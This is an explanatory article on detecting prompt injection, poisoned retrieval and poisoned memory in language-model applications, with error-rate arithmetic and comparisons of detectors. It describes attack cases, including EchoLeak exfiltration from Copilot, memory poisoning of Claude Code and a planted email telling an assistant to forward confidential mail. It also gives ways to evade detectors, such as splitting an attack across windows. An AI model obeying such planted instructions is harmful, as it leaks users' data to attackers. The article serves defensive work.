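# Detecting prompt injection, poisoned retrieval, context manipulation and poisoned memory in language-model applications

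## What the detectors look for and where they sit

A language-model application is a program that sends text to a large language model and displays or acts on its response. Many now read their user's email, search company files, browse the web and keep notes from week to week, so much of the text that reaches the model comes from people neither the user nor the developer knows. Some of these people plant text to manipulate the model. *Prompt injection*, a term from 2022, is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator. A *detector* is a component that scores a piece of text, or the model's internal state after reading it, and flags suspected attacks.

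### How a context comes together

A model's context is everything it reads before it writes a reply. It usually starts with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, followed by the user's request and earlier turns of the conversation. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the application also fetches documents from a collection and adds them to the context for the model to use in its answer. An agent, meaning a model that calls tools such as an email search or a database lookup, adds whatever each tool returns (the tool output) before it decides on its next step. An assistant with memory adds notes from earlier sessions. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes most of these parts in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and traces many of the resulting vulnerabilities to the fact that data and instructions reach the model through the same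 channel.

The application marks each part of the input as coming from the developer, the user or a tool, but the model reads everything, including the markers, as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C points out that a model only predicts the next token from the text so far. It has no built-in mechanism for separating instructions from the data it is meant to work on.

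Older systems also mixed commands with data, and were fixed by separating them. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) describes how the telephone network once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. A new standard fixed this by moving the commands to a separate channel. Databases were vulnerable to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command, until developers adopted queries that keep the two apart. Schneier and NIST both compare prompt injection to SQL injection. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix can be found. He seems right, because the similarity between the faults does not extend to the fix.

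Two papers measure the weakness directly by placing a stray instruction, unrelated to the task, either among the instructions or among the data. A model that separates instructions from data well follows the stray instruction when it is among the instructions and ignores it when it is among the data. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) introduced the measure and found that none of nine leading models of the time had a dedicated mechanism for this separation. Neither careful prompting nor fine-tuning (further training on examples) produced a model that separated them reliably and stayed useful. *ASIDE* (2025), which tries to build the separation into the model's architecture, applies the same test to 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs.

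Those nine models are old, but newer evidence supports the same conclusion. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for each role and trained small classifiers on a model's internal activations to tell which marker surrounded the text. They then tested the classifiers on text written the way users write but marked as tool output. In three of the models, the classifiers gave such text a 79% to 88% probability of being the user's, so style outweighed the marker. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion of roles was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

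### Four kinds of attack

Prompt injection comes in two forms. In *direct* prompt injection, the user types hostile instructions into the application. In *indirect* prompt injection, the user is honest, but a third party has put hostile instructions in content that the model reads on the user's behalf, such as a web page, an email or a tool output. The user is often the victim. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections*, a guide for developers, organises its advice around this division. An application can throttle or ban a user who keeps attacking it, but this doesn't help against indirect injection, where the attacker is not the user.

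*Retrieval poisoning* means planting documents in the collection behind a RAG application so that the application retrieves them for a question and they change the answer. PoisonedRAG, which NIST cites, is the standard example.

*Context-window manipulation* exploits the length, order, segmentation or role markings of the model's input, and may not contain any single passage that a reader would recognise as malicious. Text that imitates another role, of the kind Ye and colleagues measured, is both context-window manipulation and injection. This category also includes attacks that exploit the difference between how much text the model and a detector can read at once. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared fifteen detectors that read between 512 and 2,048 tokens at a time, so they have to process a long document in pieces.

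*Memory poisoning* causes an assistant to store false or hostile content that affects later sessions. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) studies a delayed form, in which the assistant saves a fabricated fact about its user and uses it after the malicious source is gone. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) classifies an instruction as prompt injection if it is placed in the current session's prompt, and as memory poisoning if it passes through persistent memory. Cisco's researchers poisoned the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes rankings of software risks. They got content from a code repository into the agent's memory, where it continued to affect the agent's behaviour across sessions, projects and reboots. Anthropic closed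 the specific path after Cisco reported it.

### Planted instructions and planted falsehoods

Retrieved documents and stored memories can contain an instruction or a false statement, and this determines which detectors can work. Suppose a company keeps its travel policy in a RAG collection, and an attacker adds a page with the wrong bank account for hotel deposits. The page contains no instructions to the model and gives the account number in the same style as the pages around it, so a model that repeats the number is working as intended.

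*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) defines an injection as text in a tool's output that directs the agent to do a task the user never gave it. The false account number does not meet this definition, so an injection detector can pass it and still be working correctly. A colleague's request to bring a laptop to a meeting does not meet it either, although it is phrased as a command. A detector that has only learned to spot commands will therefore flag the laptop request and miss the false account number.

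Threat catalogues tend to blur the difference between planted instructions and planted false statements. NIST classes the poisoning of a RAG collection as indirect prompt injection. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* summarises an OWASP category that covers retrieval stores, memory and context windows together, and names both planting "false knowledge" and triggering hidden behaviour as the aims. This grouping suits a list of threats but can mislead someone choosing a detector, because a product that "detects indirect prompt injection" may never have been trained or tested on plain false statements. Detecting a false statement takes other evidence: where the document came from, whether other documents on the subject agree with it, and how the answer changes when the document is left out.

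### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant inside Microsoft's office software. According to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, it can reach a business's emails, stored files, Teams chats and internal documents. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a flaw that let an outsider steal such data by sending an employee a single email. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot could read the email along with the internal material, and confidential content then went to a server the attacker controlled, without the employee clicking on anything. The email got past both Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts and the safeguards on Copilot's output.

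Aim Labs, the research group that found the flaw, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft deployed a fix in May, and the details became public on 11 June with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a real victim. That is hard to reconcile with Reddy and Gujral's description of it as the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft from a production system. Willison (2025), a software developer who follows these attacks, called it an extended variant of a flaw already found in a dozen products. He listed the conditions these cases share: access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out.

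EchoLeak is therefore good evidence of what an attacker could do, but little evidence of how often attackers do it. Public data on frequency is sparse. OWASP (2026) drew on thousands of real incidents for its latest list of risks to language-model applications. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running, but it would have missed the top ten if ranked by raw incident counts. OWASP explains that security teams fight injection hard, so few clean cases reach a public database. That may be true, but the count would also be low if attackers had found easier ways in.

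### Detection and its alternatives

Liu sorts the defences into three families. One trains the model to ignore instructions that turn up in data. This helps. In Ye and colleagues' agent test, ordinary injections succeeded at most 2% of the time against every model but one. But they suspect that the models have learned to recognise familiar attacks and still do not track who is speaking, which would leave them vulnerable to unfamiliar ones. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, a model it has since replaced, it reported results for web browser attacks by an attacker who adapted to the defences and had 100 attempts per environment. The attacker succeeded in 8.0% of attacks on the model alone and in 1.4% once the company's newer safeguards, which included detectors, were on. Anthropic still called a 1% success rate a meaningful risk.

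Another family of defences designs the system to keep untrusted data away from the component that plans actions. David C favours this approach and relays the rule that a model processing a stranger's text should have no more privileges than the stranger. This makes an assistant less useful, because it can do little with an email except describe it.

Detection, the remaining family of defences, checks the text separately and leaves the model and the agent unchanged. Liu says this makes detectors the easiest defence to adopt. It also means that whatever a detector misses reaches a model with all its usual capabilities, unless another defence is in place.

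### Following one request

Anthropic gives the example of a routine task in which a user asks an assistant to read recent emails and draft replies to any meeting requests. One email looks like a vendor's inquiry but contains hidden instructions to forward confidential mail to an outside address. If the assistant can also consult the company's travel policy and keeps notes on the user's preferences, there are seven places to put a detector.

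The earliest detector sits at *document ingestion*, when the company loads its documents into the collection, before the user makes a request. It can examine each document once and at length, but without access to the questions the document will later help answer. When the user types the request, a detector on *user input* can check it for direct injection. In this case it should find none, because the user is the person to protect.

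The assistant then fetches the passages of the travel policy that bear on the proposed meetings. A detector at *retrieval* has access to the question and the few documents competing to answer it, which the ingestion check lacked. The assistant also loads its notes on the user, and a detector at *memory read* can inspect those. How well that works depends on how the application loads memories. The detector in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* watches only the order and timing of tool calls, so it needs the agent to fetch memories through a visible call. If the application inserts memories directly into the context, the detector has no such call to observe.

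Next the assistant searches the mailbox, and the vendor's message arrives as *tool output*. Anthropic's guide for developers recommends passing each raw output to a small model first and returning the content to the agent only if that model detects no injection. Otherwise, the agent gets an error or a stripped summary.

If earlier detectors miss the message, a detector on the *final action* can examine what the assistant is about to do. Forwarding mail to an outsider is a strange response to a request for draft replies, however the message was worded. But this check comes late, and a false figure in a draft looks the same as a correct one. Finally, the assistant may save a note, perhaps that this vendor is a trusted contact. A detector at *memory write* can compare the note with the email that prompted it, which may no longer be available in the next session.

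The consequences of a false alarm depend on how the application responds to it. In the deployments Liu considers, the application drops a flagged output or stops and asks a human, so a false alarm can prevent the user's task from being completed. Kale and Vishwanath describe a layered arrangement in which a fast filter screens everything and sends only what it flags to a slower check, such as a second language model. A false alarm at the filter then results in one more slow check.

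### Counting the errors

Most detectors produce a score, often between 0 and 1, and the *threshold* is the score above which an item gets flagged. Suppose a team runs a detector over 100 attacks and 1,000 harmless tool outputs, with these invented results:

| Items tested | Number | Flagged at threshold 0.5 | Flagged at threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 80 | 55 |
| Harmless items | 1,000 | 50 | 10 |

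The *detection rate*, or true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of attacks that the detector flags, which is 80% at the lower threshold. The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. Raising the threshold to 0.9 lowers the false-positive rate to 1% and the detection rate to 55%. Researchers would report that second setting as a TPR of 55% at 1% FPR.

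*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the share of all possible pairs of one attack and one harmless item in which the attack has the higher score. There are 100,000 such pairs here, so if the attack scores higher in 93,000 of them, the AUROC is 0.93. A detector that guesses at random scores 0.5, and one that ranks every attack above every harmless item scores 1. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors, but a team has to run its detector at a particular threshold, and two detectors with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of attacks at 1% FPR.

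In Liu's tests, PIGuard, a published detector, gave a score of 1.00 to a banking tool's short message confirming a password update. At its default threshold, PIGuard flags that message and stops a harmless task. But when the threshold is high enough to hold false alarms to 1%, PIGuard misses almost every injected output in the same benchmark.

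## How many false alarms an application can afford

Even with a false-positive rate of 1%, a detector can flag more harmless items than there are attacks, because most of what an application reads is harmless.

### From error rates to alarms

Suppose an application screens 1,000,000 tool outputs, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are attacks. A detector with an 80% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate flags 800 of the attacks and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless outputs. Its *precision*, the share of its alarms that are real attacks, is 800 out of 10,790, or 7.4%. Reviewers will dismiss about twelve false alarms for every attack they find.

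In general, with the base rate written as π:

precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

The numerator is the share of all items that are attacks and raise an alarm. The denominator adds the share that are harmless and raise one. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% leaves 999 false alarms and raises precision to about 44%. Better detection helps much less, because a detector that caught every attack at a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of only 9.1%. About half the alarms are real when the false-positive rate equals the base rate times the detection rate, which is 0.08% here.

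A detector can be good at ranking attacks above harmless activity and still raise too many false alarms when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) includes a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. When its threshold is set to catch 80% of attacks and 2% of agent runs are under attack, it raises 12.2 false alerts for every true one. When 0.1% of runs are under attack, its precision (the share of alerts that are true) is 0.4%. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests a fine-tuned text classifier that ranks injections above harmless text almost perfectly. Its precision falls from 89% when one input in ten is an injection to 7% when one in a thousand is. Both papers calculated the figures for rare attacks from error rates on test sets, so the detectors could do better or worse on live traffic.

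The formula also uses a single false-positive rate, which is an average over different kinds of harmless text. The detector with the AUROC of 0.879 flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. At a 2% base rate, its precision would be about 12% on purely ordinary traffic and about 4% on purely difficult traffic. A given detector will therefore raise more false alarms in a security team's assistant, which reads articles about prompt injection all day, than in a travel agent's.

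### What false alarms do to tasks

Users notice failed tasks, and a task usually involves several tool outputs. If the application stops a task whenever the detector flags any of its outputs, a harmless task finishes only if every output passes. Each output passes with probability 1 − f, where f is the false-positive rate. If the errors are independent, all n outputs pass with probability (1 − f)^n, so the share of harmless tasks that the detector stops is:

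1 − (1 − f)^n

If a task has ten screened outputs, each with an independent 1% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false alarm is 9.6%. With fifty outputs it is about 40%. When this chance is small, it is close to the number of outputs times the false-positive rate, so a team that wants to wrongly stop no more than 1% of ten-output tasks needs a false-positive rate of about 0.1%.

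A detector's errors tend to be correlated. If it wrongly flags one password confirmation, it will probably flag the next. When false alarms cluster in the same tasks, the same item-level rate stops fewer tasks, because a second alarm can't stop a task that has already stopped. With ten outputs per task and a 1% rate, the share of stopped tasks can range from 1%, if every output in the affected tasks is flagged, to 10%, if no task has more than one flagged output. Liu's replay of 97 simulated tasks fits this pattern. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the harmless outputs. At an average of 3.5 outputs per task, independent errors would stop about 70% of tasks, but the measured share was 59.8%. Some of the gap comes from variation in task length, which also lowers the share.

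Even with the lower number, correlated errors can make one kind of task fail every time for the same users, however often they retry. When errors are independent, failures are spread across tasks and users, and a second attempt will often succeed. Correlated failures are easy to spot in the logs, though, and a team can sometimes fix them by adding one exception.

### How rare attacks are

Two studies from 2026 measured how often planted text turns up in real material. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. Their sample covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They reviewed the matches partly by hand and partly in groups of near-identical cases, and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages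 belonging to 285 hosts, or about 8 pages per million.

More than half of the 20,350 pages that matched a phrase were false alarms, often tutorials or news articles about prompt injection. Google had the same problem when it scanned Common Crawl, and described an "overwhelming number of false positive detections", many of them in research papers and educational posts.

The figure of 8 per million is a lower bound, because the search missed disguised wording, most languages other than English, and pages that show their hostile text only to AI agents. But many of the injections it found are hardly attacks. In a wider collection of 15,387 confirmed instances, which adds finds from two internet-scanning services, about 4,100 were meant to stop AI systems reusing the page's content, about 3,100 to expose bots, and only 13 to extract data. An operator may not want an alarm for text asking that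 a website not be used as training data.

*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a far higher rate among job applicants. The sample was two datasets, 196,682 resumes in all, from the recruiting platform hireEZ. Simple rules picked out text that a human reader would not see, such as white letters on a white background, and a language model then judged whether the hidden text was an attempt at manipulation. The method flagged 2,030 resumes, 1.19% of one dataset and 0.91% of the other. Manual checks put its precision at 86%, so probably about 1,750 of the flagged resumes were real cases.

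Over 90% of the flagged resumes contained only hidden data, such as lists of skills, with no instruction to a model. Applicants were already hiding such data in 2019, presumably to fool keyword searches. If only hidden instructions count, the rate across the two datasets combined is about 0.07%. In the dataset with the longer history, the share of all resumes that were flagged was between 0.6% and 0.8% until 2023, about 1.2% in 2024 and 0.67% in late 2025.

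So the base rate differs by a factor of more than a thousand between resumes and web pages, and a detector's precision changes with it. For a detector that catches 80% of attacks:

| Base rate | Precision at 1% FPR | Precision at 0.1% FPR | Precision at 0.01% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (resumes with hidden text of any kind) | 45% | 89% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 7.4% | 44% | 89% |
| 8 per million (web pages) | 0.06% | 0.6% | 6% |

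Neither study sampled private emails or the tool outputs of working agents. Kale and Vishwanath assume that 1% of tool outputs carry an attack when they estimate the running costs of their probes. This rate is close to the resume figure and makes any detector look better than it would on ordinary web pages.

A detector's precision matters as well as its detection rate. Zhang and colleagues ran existing general-purpose detectors on 10,000 resumes, of which 1% contained confirmed hidden text. DataSentinel caught 87% of these, but its precision was 0.9% because it flagged nearly every resume. PromptArmor had a precision of 58% but caught 7%. The test was hard for these detectors because they look for instructions and most of the hidden text contained none, but a recruiter's application would face the same kind of text.

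### How much harmless data a low rate needs

A team needs a large test set to show that its detector has a false-positive rate of 0.1% or lower. If the true rate is f, the chance of no false alarms in n independent harmless items is (1 − f)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives roughly 3/n. This result, called the *rule of three*, means that a team that sees no false alarms in n such items can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n.

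Two of the detectors that Liu tested flagged none of 339 harmless tool outputs. By the rule of three, this is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.9%. One of the two, Horizon-Labs, flagged 0.7% of 1,533 outputs from a second benchmark. To support a claim that the rate is at most 0.1%, a team needs about 3,000 harmless items without an alarm. Even a detector whose true rate is 0.05%, half the target, will raise at least one alarm in 3,000 items 78% of the time. With one alarm, the team needs about 4,700 items to support the same claim, and with two it needs about 6,300.

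The same arithmetic applies to missed attacks. Zhang and colleagues checked 100 of the 61,151 resumes that both of their detection methods had passed and found no hidden text, which they take as a sign that misses are rare. With a sample of only 100, up to 3% of the passed resumes, or about 1,800, could still contain hidden text. The two methods together found only about 720 real cases in that dataset, so the true prevalence could be several times their estimate.

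The items also have to be independent. *Persistent Billable State* (2026), which concerns attacks that run up an agent's bill, reports a detector with no false alarms in 210 harmless runs and correctly gives an upper bound of 1.4%. Five rounds of the same scenarios produced two false alarms in 1,050 runs. Those runs provide less evidence than 1,050 different scenarios would, because a scenario that raises no false alarm once will usually raise none again. Liu's 339 outputs likewise came from 97 tasks. For a claim about stopped tasks, the right count is 97, and the bound is about 3%.

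The sample used to set a threshold also has to resemble the application's traffic. Kale and Vishwanath set thresholds for their probe to flag 1% of normal tool outputs in the applications it was trained on. In new applications, the same thresholds flagged between 1% and 7%, depending on the model. They also project that, in familiar applications, the number of outputs sent for a second check would rise from 21,000 to 47,000 per million if a quarter of normal outputs contained a harmless instruction to a human reader.

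The best source of harmless data is therefore the application's own logs. A team can run the detector on them without acting on its alarms and have someone read only the items it flags. The rest don't need labels, since a missed attack is not a false alarm, and attacks are too rare to change the count of harmless items much. The team should choose the threshold on one part of the data and measure the false-positive rate on another, because a threshold tuned and tested on the same items will look better than it is.

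### Setting the budget

Suppose an assistant handles 20,000 tasks a day with ten screened outputs per task, for a total of 200,000 outputs a day. All figures for this assistant are invented.

Reviewer time sets one limit. If each flagged task waits for a three-minute review and the reviewers have ten hours a day between them, they can clear 200 alarms a day, so the false-positive rate can be at most 0.1%. Interruptions to harmless tasks set another. If the company will accept an interruption in one harmless task out of 200, the formula for tasks gives a maximum rate of 0.05%. The application has to meet the lower limit, which is about 100 false alarms a day.

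Next the team checks whether the detector is worth running at that setting. The average cost of a missed attack is the damage it would do multiplied by the chance that the model obeys it. When Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise pages containing real injections, the closed-source models followed 0.6% of the injections and the small open models followed 4.2%. Most of these injections were generic, and one written for a particular assistant would probably succeed more often. Suppose the chance is 2% and the damage is $5,000. A miss then costs $100 on average. Suppose also that a false alarm costs $5 in delay and staff time. At a base rate of 0.01% there are 20 attacks a day, and a detector that catches 60% of them saves $1,200 a day and costs $500 in false alarms.

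Even if reviewers and users would tolerate more false alarms, loosening the threshold could lose money. If a false-positive rate of 0.1% raised detection to 66%, the extra 100 false alarms would cost $500 and the extra attacks caught would save $120, so the team should keep the current threshold. If flagged outputs went to a second automatic check instead of a person, each false alarm would cost a fraction of a cent and the application could afford many more of them.

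The base rate is the weak point in this calculation. At the web-page figure of 8 per million, the assistant would meet fewer than two attacks a day, and the detector would save about $96 but cost $500. A few weeks of logged alarms will give a better estimate than either published study. However, a team can't predict a targeted attack like EchoLeak from its logs, and one successful attack of that kind could cost more than years of false alarms. A team that mainly fears such an attack should keep the false-alarm ceilings set by its reviewers and users, and pick the detector that catches the most attacks within them.

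To support a claim that this assistant's false-alarm rate is at most 0.05%, the team needs at least 6,000 harmless outputs without an alarm. The assistant produces that many in less than an hour, but the team should draw the sample from several weeks and as many kinds of task as possible.

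## Classifiers that read the text

A small text classifier is the most common way to screen every tool output, and it uses the least compute. It takes a passage and returns the probability that the passage is an attack. Two simpler kinds of filter came before it.

### Keyword and perplexity filters

A keyword filter flags text that matches a list of phrases, such as those that tell a model to disregard its instructions. It takes almost no compute, and a reviewer can easily see why it flagged something. But attackers can evade it by rewording, and articles about prompt injection trigger it, as happened in Khodayari and colleagues' search of the web. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) tested a detector on 8,276 attacks from three public collections that were not used to design it. The results on all three suggested that pattern matching can detect at most 35% to 45% of subtle indirect injections.

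A perplexity filter uses a small language model to measure how predictable a text is. If the model gives the i-th of n tokens a probability pᵢ, based on the tokens before it, then:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ)

Random characters have a higher perplexity than ordinary prose. Some attackers use a search program to choose an attack's tokens, and the result often looks like gibberish, which a perplexity filter can catch. The filter misses attacks written in fluent English, because they are as predictable as other prose, and it tends to flag harmless serial numbers and unusual code.

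### From text to score

Suppose an email has 1,200 tokens and the classifier reads 512 at a time, or roughly 400 words of English. The application cuts the email into three windows and passes each to an *encoder*, a transformer that processes all the tokens of a window together. The encoder starts with a list of numbers for each token. In every layer, it updates each list using the tokens on both sides, so "ignore" can end up with different numbers in a question about a software warning and in a command to a model. From the finished lists, a last step computes two raw scores, *a* for attack and *h* for harmless, and turns them into a probability:

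P(attack) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eʰ)

Raw scores of 2 and −1, for example, give a probability of 95%.

If the three windows of the email score 0.02, 0.04 and 0.93, the application compares the highest score with its threshold, so it flags the email at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.95. Taking the highest score gives a long document more chances to raise a false alarm. If each window independently has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 2% of harmless 20-window documents would raise one. An attacker can also spread an attack over several windows so that none of them looks suspicious. Many detectors don't split text. When Liu ran fifteen detectors as their documentation describes, most cut off text beyond their limit, so an attack at the end of a long page would never reach the classifier unless the application split the page first.

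Developers train the classifier on texts labelled as attacks or harmless. The usual *loss*, the quantity that training reduces, is −log of the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. An attack scored at 0.95 adds 0.05 to the loss, and one scored at 0.05 adds 3.0. This loss penalises false alarms and misses equally, but harmless texts vastly outnumber attacks in live traffic, so developers have to correct for the imbalance when they choose the threshold.

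An encoder of this kind outputs only scores, so no instruction in the text can make it write something else. Mozilla.ai's post *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* suggests this is probably why every dedicated injection detector it tested was an encoder. An attacker can still search for wording that gets a low score.

### Early classifiers and PromptShield

Most early detectors were versions of DeBERTa, a Microsoft encoder with 184 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), fine-tuned on known attacks. ProtectAI released two, in 2023 and 2024, and Meta's first Prompt Guard (2024) used a multilingual version with 279 million parameters. Their quality varied a lot. Liu left two other early classifiers, from deepset and fmops, out of his comparison because they flagged every passage he gave them from software README files. The fmops model also flagged two of five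 plain sentences like "The weather is nice today."

In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) argued that developers had been judging detectors by the wrong metrics. They said that because attacks are rare, a team should first set a low false-positive rate and then measure how many attacks the detector catches at that rate. They built a test of about 24,000 items that mixes chatbot conversations with application text, which combines an instruction with data. They labelled all the conversations harmless, reasoning that users are unlikely to attack themselves.

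At its default threshold of 0.5, the first Prompt Guard caught 22.8% of the attacks in this test and flagged 2.9% of the harmless items. Jacob and colleagues had to raise the threshold to 0.99988 to bring the false-positive rate down to 1%, and detection fell to 12.8%. Meta had reported 71% detection at the same false-positive rate on its own test. The best of the other detectors caught 20.4%.

Jacob and colleagues then trained their own detector, also called PromptShield, on 20,000 English texts, half of them attacks. They tried six base models:

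| Base model | Parameters | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-small | 61 million | 0.942 | 7.6% | 3.1% |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 184 million | 0.976 | 43.2% | 31.5% |
| FLAN-T5-base | 223 million | 0.971 | 70.7% | 34.7% |
| FLAN-T5-large | 751 million | 0.985 | 55.6% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | 0.960 | 67.3% | 30.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% |

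The largest model is clearly the best and the smallest clearly the worst, but size explains little of the difference among the others. Training data also matters. The DeBERTa version is the same size as several older detectors and caught at least twice as many attacks at 1% FPR. Part of that lead comes from the training and test sets sharing the same four attack strategies, though with different trigger phrases and source texts. Jacob and colleagues also chose each threshold on the test data, and say they should have used a separate set.

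At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, the limit for the invented assistant in the previous section, the Llama 8B version caught 47.5%. The DeBERTa version had no usable threshold that kept false alarms that low. Dropping chatbot conversations from the training data raised detection on application text at 0.05% from 53.7% to 70.9%. A team that screens only application text would gain 17 points from this change, though Jacob and colleagues call the difference modest. The change also raised the false-alarm rate on conversations from 0.06% to 0.32%, which matters to a model provider that screens everyone's traffic.

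These figures don't cover agents, because PromptShield's data contains no tool calls or multi-turn conversations. It also contains no attacks optimised by a search program.

### Over-defence and PIGuard

*Over-defence* is a detector's tendency to flag harmless text because it contains words that are common in attacks. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) gives the example "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?" ProtectAI's second detector classified this question as an injection and gave extremely high weight to the word "ignore". The error comes from the training data. If "ignore" appears mostly in attacks, a classifier can reduce its loss by treating the word as evidence of an attack, whatever the rest of the sentence says.

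To measure the problem, Li and Liu built a test set called NotInject. They ranked words by how much more often they appear in attacks than in harmless prompts, then used a language model and three human raters to narrow the list. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote harmless sentences containing one, two or three of the words. The set has 339 sentences, 113 of each kind, on subjects from daily life to programming. ProtectAI's second detector accepted 56.6% of them as harmless, and the first Prompt Guard accepted 0.9%. The Prompt Guard result may partly reflect which of its labels Li and Liu counted. Jacob and colleagues found that Prompt Guard applies its "injection" label even to "hello!", so they consulted the developers and used its "jailbreak" label instead.

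NotInject contains no attacks, so a detector that never flags anything would get a perfect score. Llama Guard 3, Meta's content-moderation model, let through 99.7% of NotInject's sentences but caught only 28.3% of the attacks in Li and Liu's other tests.

Li and Liu's own detector, PIGuard (originally InjecGuard), is a DeBERTa classifier with 184 million parameters and a 512-token limit. Its training set has 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 attacks, mostly from 20 public datasets. To counter over-defence, Li and Liu first trained the classifier in the usual way, then gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token can be an attack, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. GPT-4o-mini wrote 1,000 harmless sentences using combinations of the flagged tokens, and Li and Liu added these to the training data and retrained the classifier from scratch. "Ignore" now appeared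 in many harmless sentences, so the word alone no longer separated the two classes.

This raised the share of NotInject sentences that the detector passed from 64.3% to 87.3%, and detection of attacks from 76.0% to 77.4%. Fine-tuning the finished model on the same sentences, instead of training again from the start, only reached 68.1% on NotInject. Increasing the number of added sentences from 500 to 2,000 raised the share of NotInject passed from 74.6% to 92.6% but lowered the share of attacks caught from 80.6% to 71.1%, although Li and Liu call the method "Mitigating Over-defense for Free". They chose 1,000 because it gave the best average, apparently on the same test sets that they report.

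The attack figure of 77.4% is the average of 86.4% on PINT, a test set from the security company Lakera, and 68.3% on BIPIA, a benchmark of attacks placed in emails, tables and other content. At its default threshold, PIGuard also flagged 4.6% of the harmless items in PINT, 12.7% of NotInject and 23.9% of the harmless prompts in a third set, WildGuard. These rates are all far higher than most applications can tolerate. The revised paper, *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), claims a 30.4% improvement over the best existing model, but that is a relative gain in average accuracy. In the 2024 version, a 30.8% relative gain was a rise from 63.8% to 83.5%. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *InjecGuard* describes the renamed model as an upgrade, although Liu got identical scores from both versions on all his data.

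Mozilla.ai's test shows that a detector can score well and still have a high false-alarm rate. PIGuard was the only detector that did well on both BIPIA emails and BIPIA tables. On the emails, it detected 96% of attacks with a precision of 79%. The test had about as many attacks as harmless prompts, so PIGuard must have flagged about a quarter of the harmless ones. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, the same error rates would give a precision of about 0.4%. The harmless prompts came from WildGuard, not from emails, and PIGuard had trained on 1,116 items from BIPIA's training portion.

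### Prompt Guard 2

A *jailbreak* is text that gets a model to break its safety rules, and jailbreaks are often worded like prompt injections. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's second Prompt Guard, a classifier that looks only for explicit jailbreak techniques in user prompts or third-party content. These include orders to override earlier instructions, demands that the model take on a new role, and formatting that imitates the application's own markers. Such text is repetitive enough for a small model to recognise. A polite request to forward a file uses none of these techniques, so the classifier is not designed to catch it, even if an attacker planted it.

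Prompt Guard 2 comes in two sizes, which Meta calls 86M and 22M. Liu lists them at 279 million and 71 million parameters, probably because Meta's figures leave out the table that converts tokens into numbers. Both models read up to 512 tokens at a time, and Meta's documentation recommends splitting longer texts. Meta trained them on a larger and more varied set of harmless and malicious texts than it used for the first version. It also added an energy term to the loss. Energy is computed from the classifier's raw scores before they become probabilities, and such a term can discourage extreme confidence on text unlike the training data. Meta made another change to counter attackers who disguise words by breaking them up or inserting spaces.

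On a private Meta test set in English, the larger model caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at 1% FPR and the smaller one caught 88.7%. The first Prompt Guard caught 21.2%, but its AUROC was slightly higher than the larger new model's (0.987 against 0.98), so a team choosing between those two by AUROC would have picked the worse one. The smaller new model takes 19 milliseconds to process 512 tokens on a data-centre graphics processor, and the larger takes 92.

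Published detection rates for the first Prompt Guard at a false positive rate of about 1% vary widely. Meta reported 71% and 21.2%, Jacob and colleagues 12.8%, and Liu between 1.5% and 36.0% on his four sets of attacks. Because results vary so much between tests, the larger new model's 97.5% on a private set is weak evidence of how well it would work in another application. Liu measured 69.4% for it on one set of simulated tool outputs.

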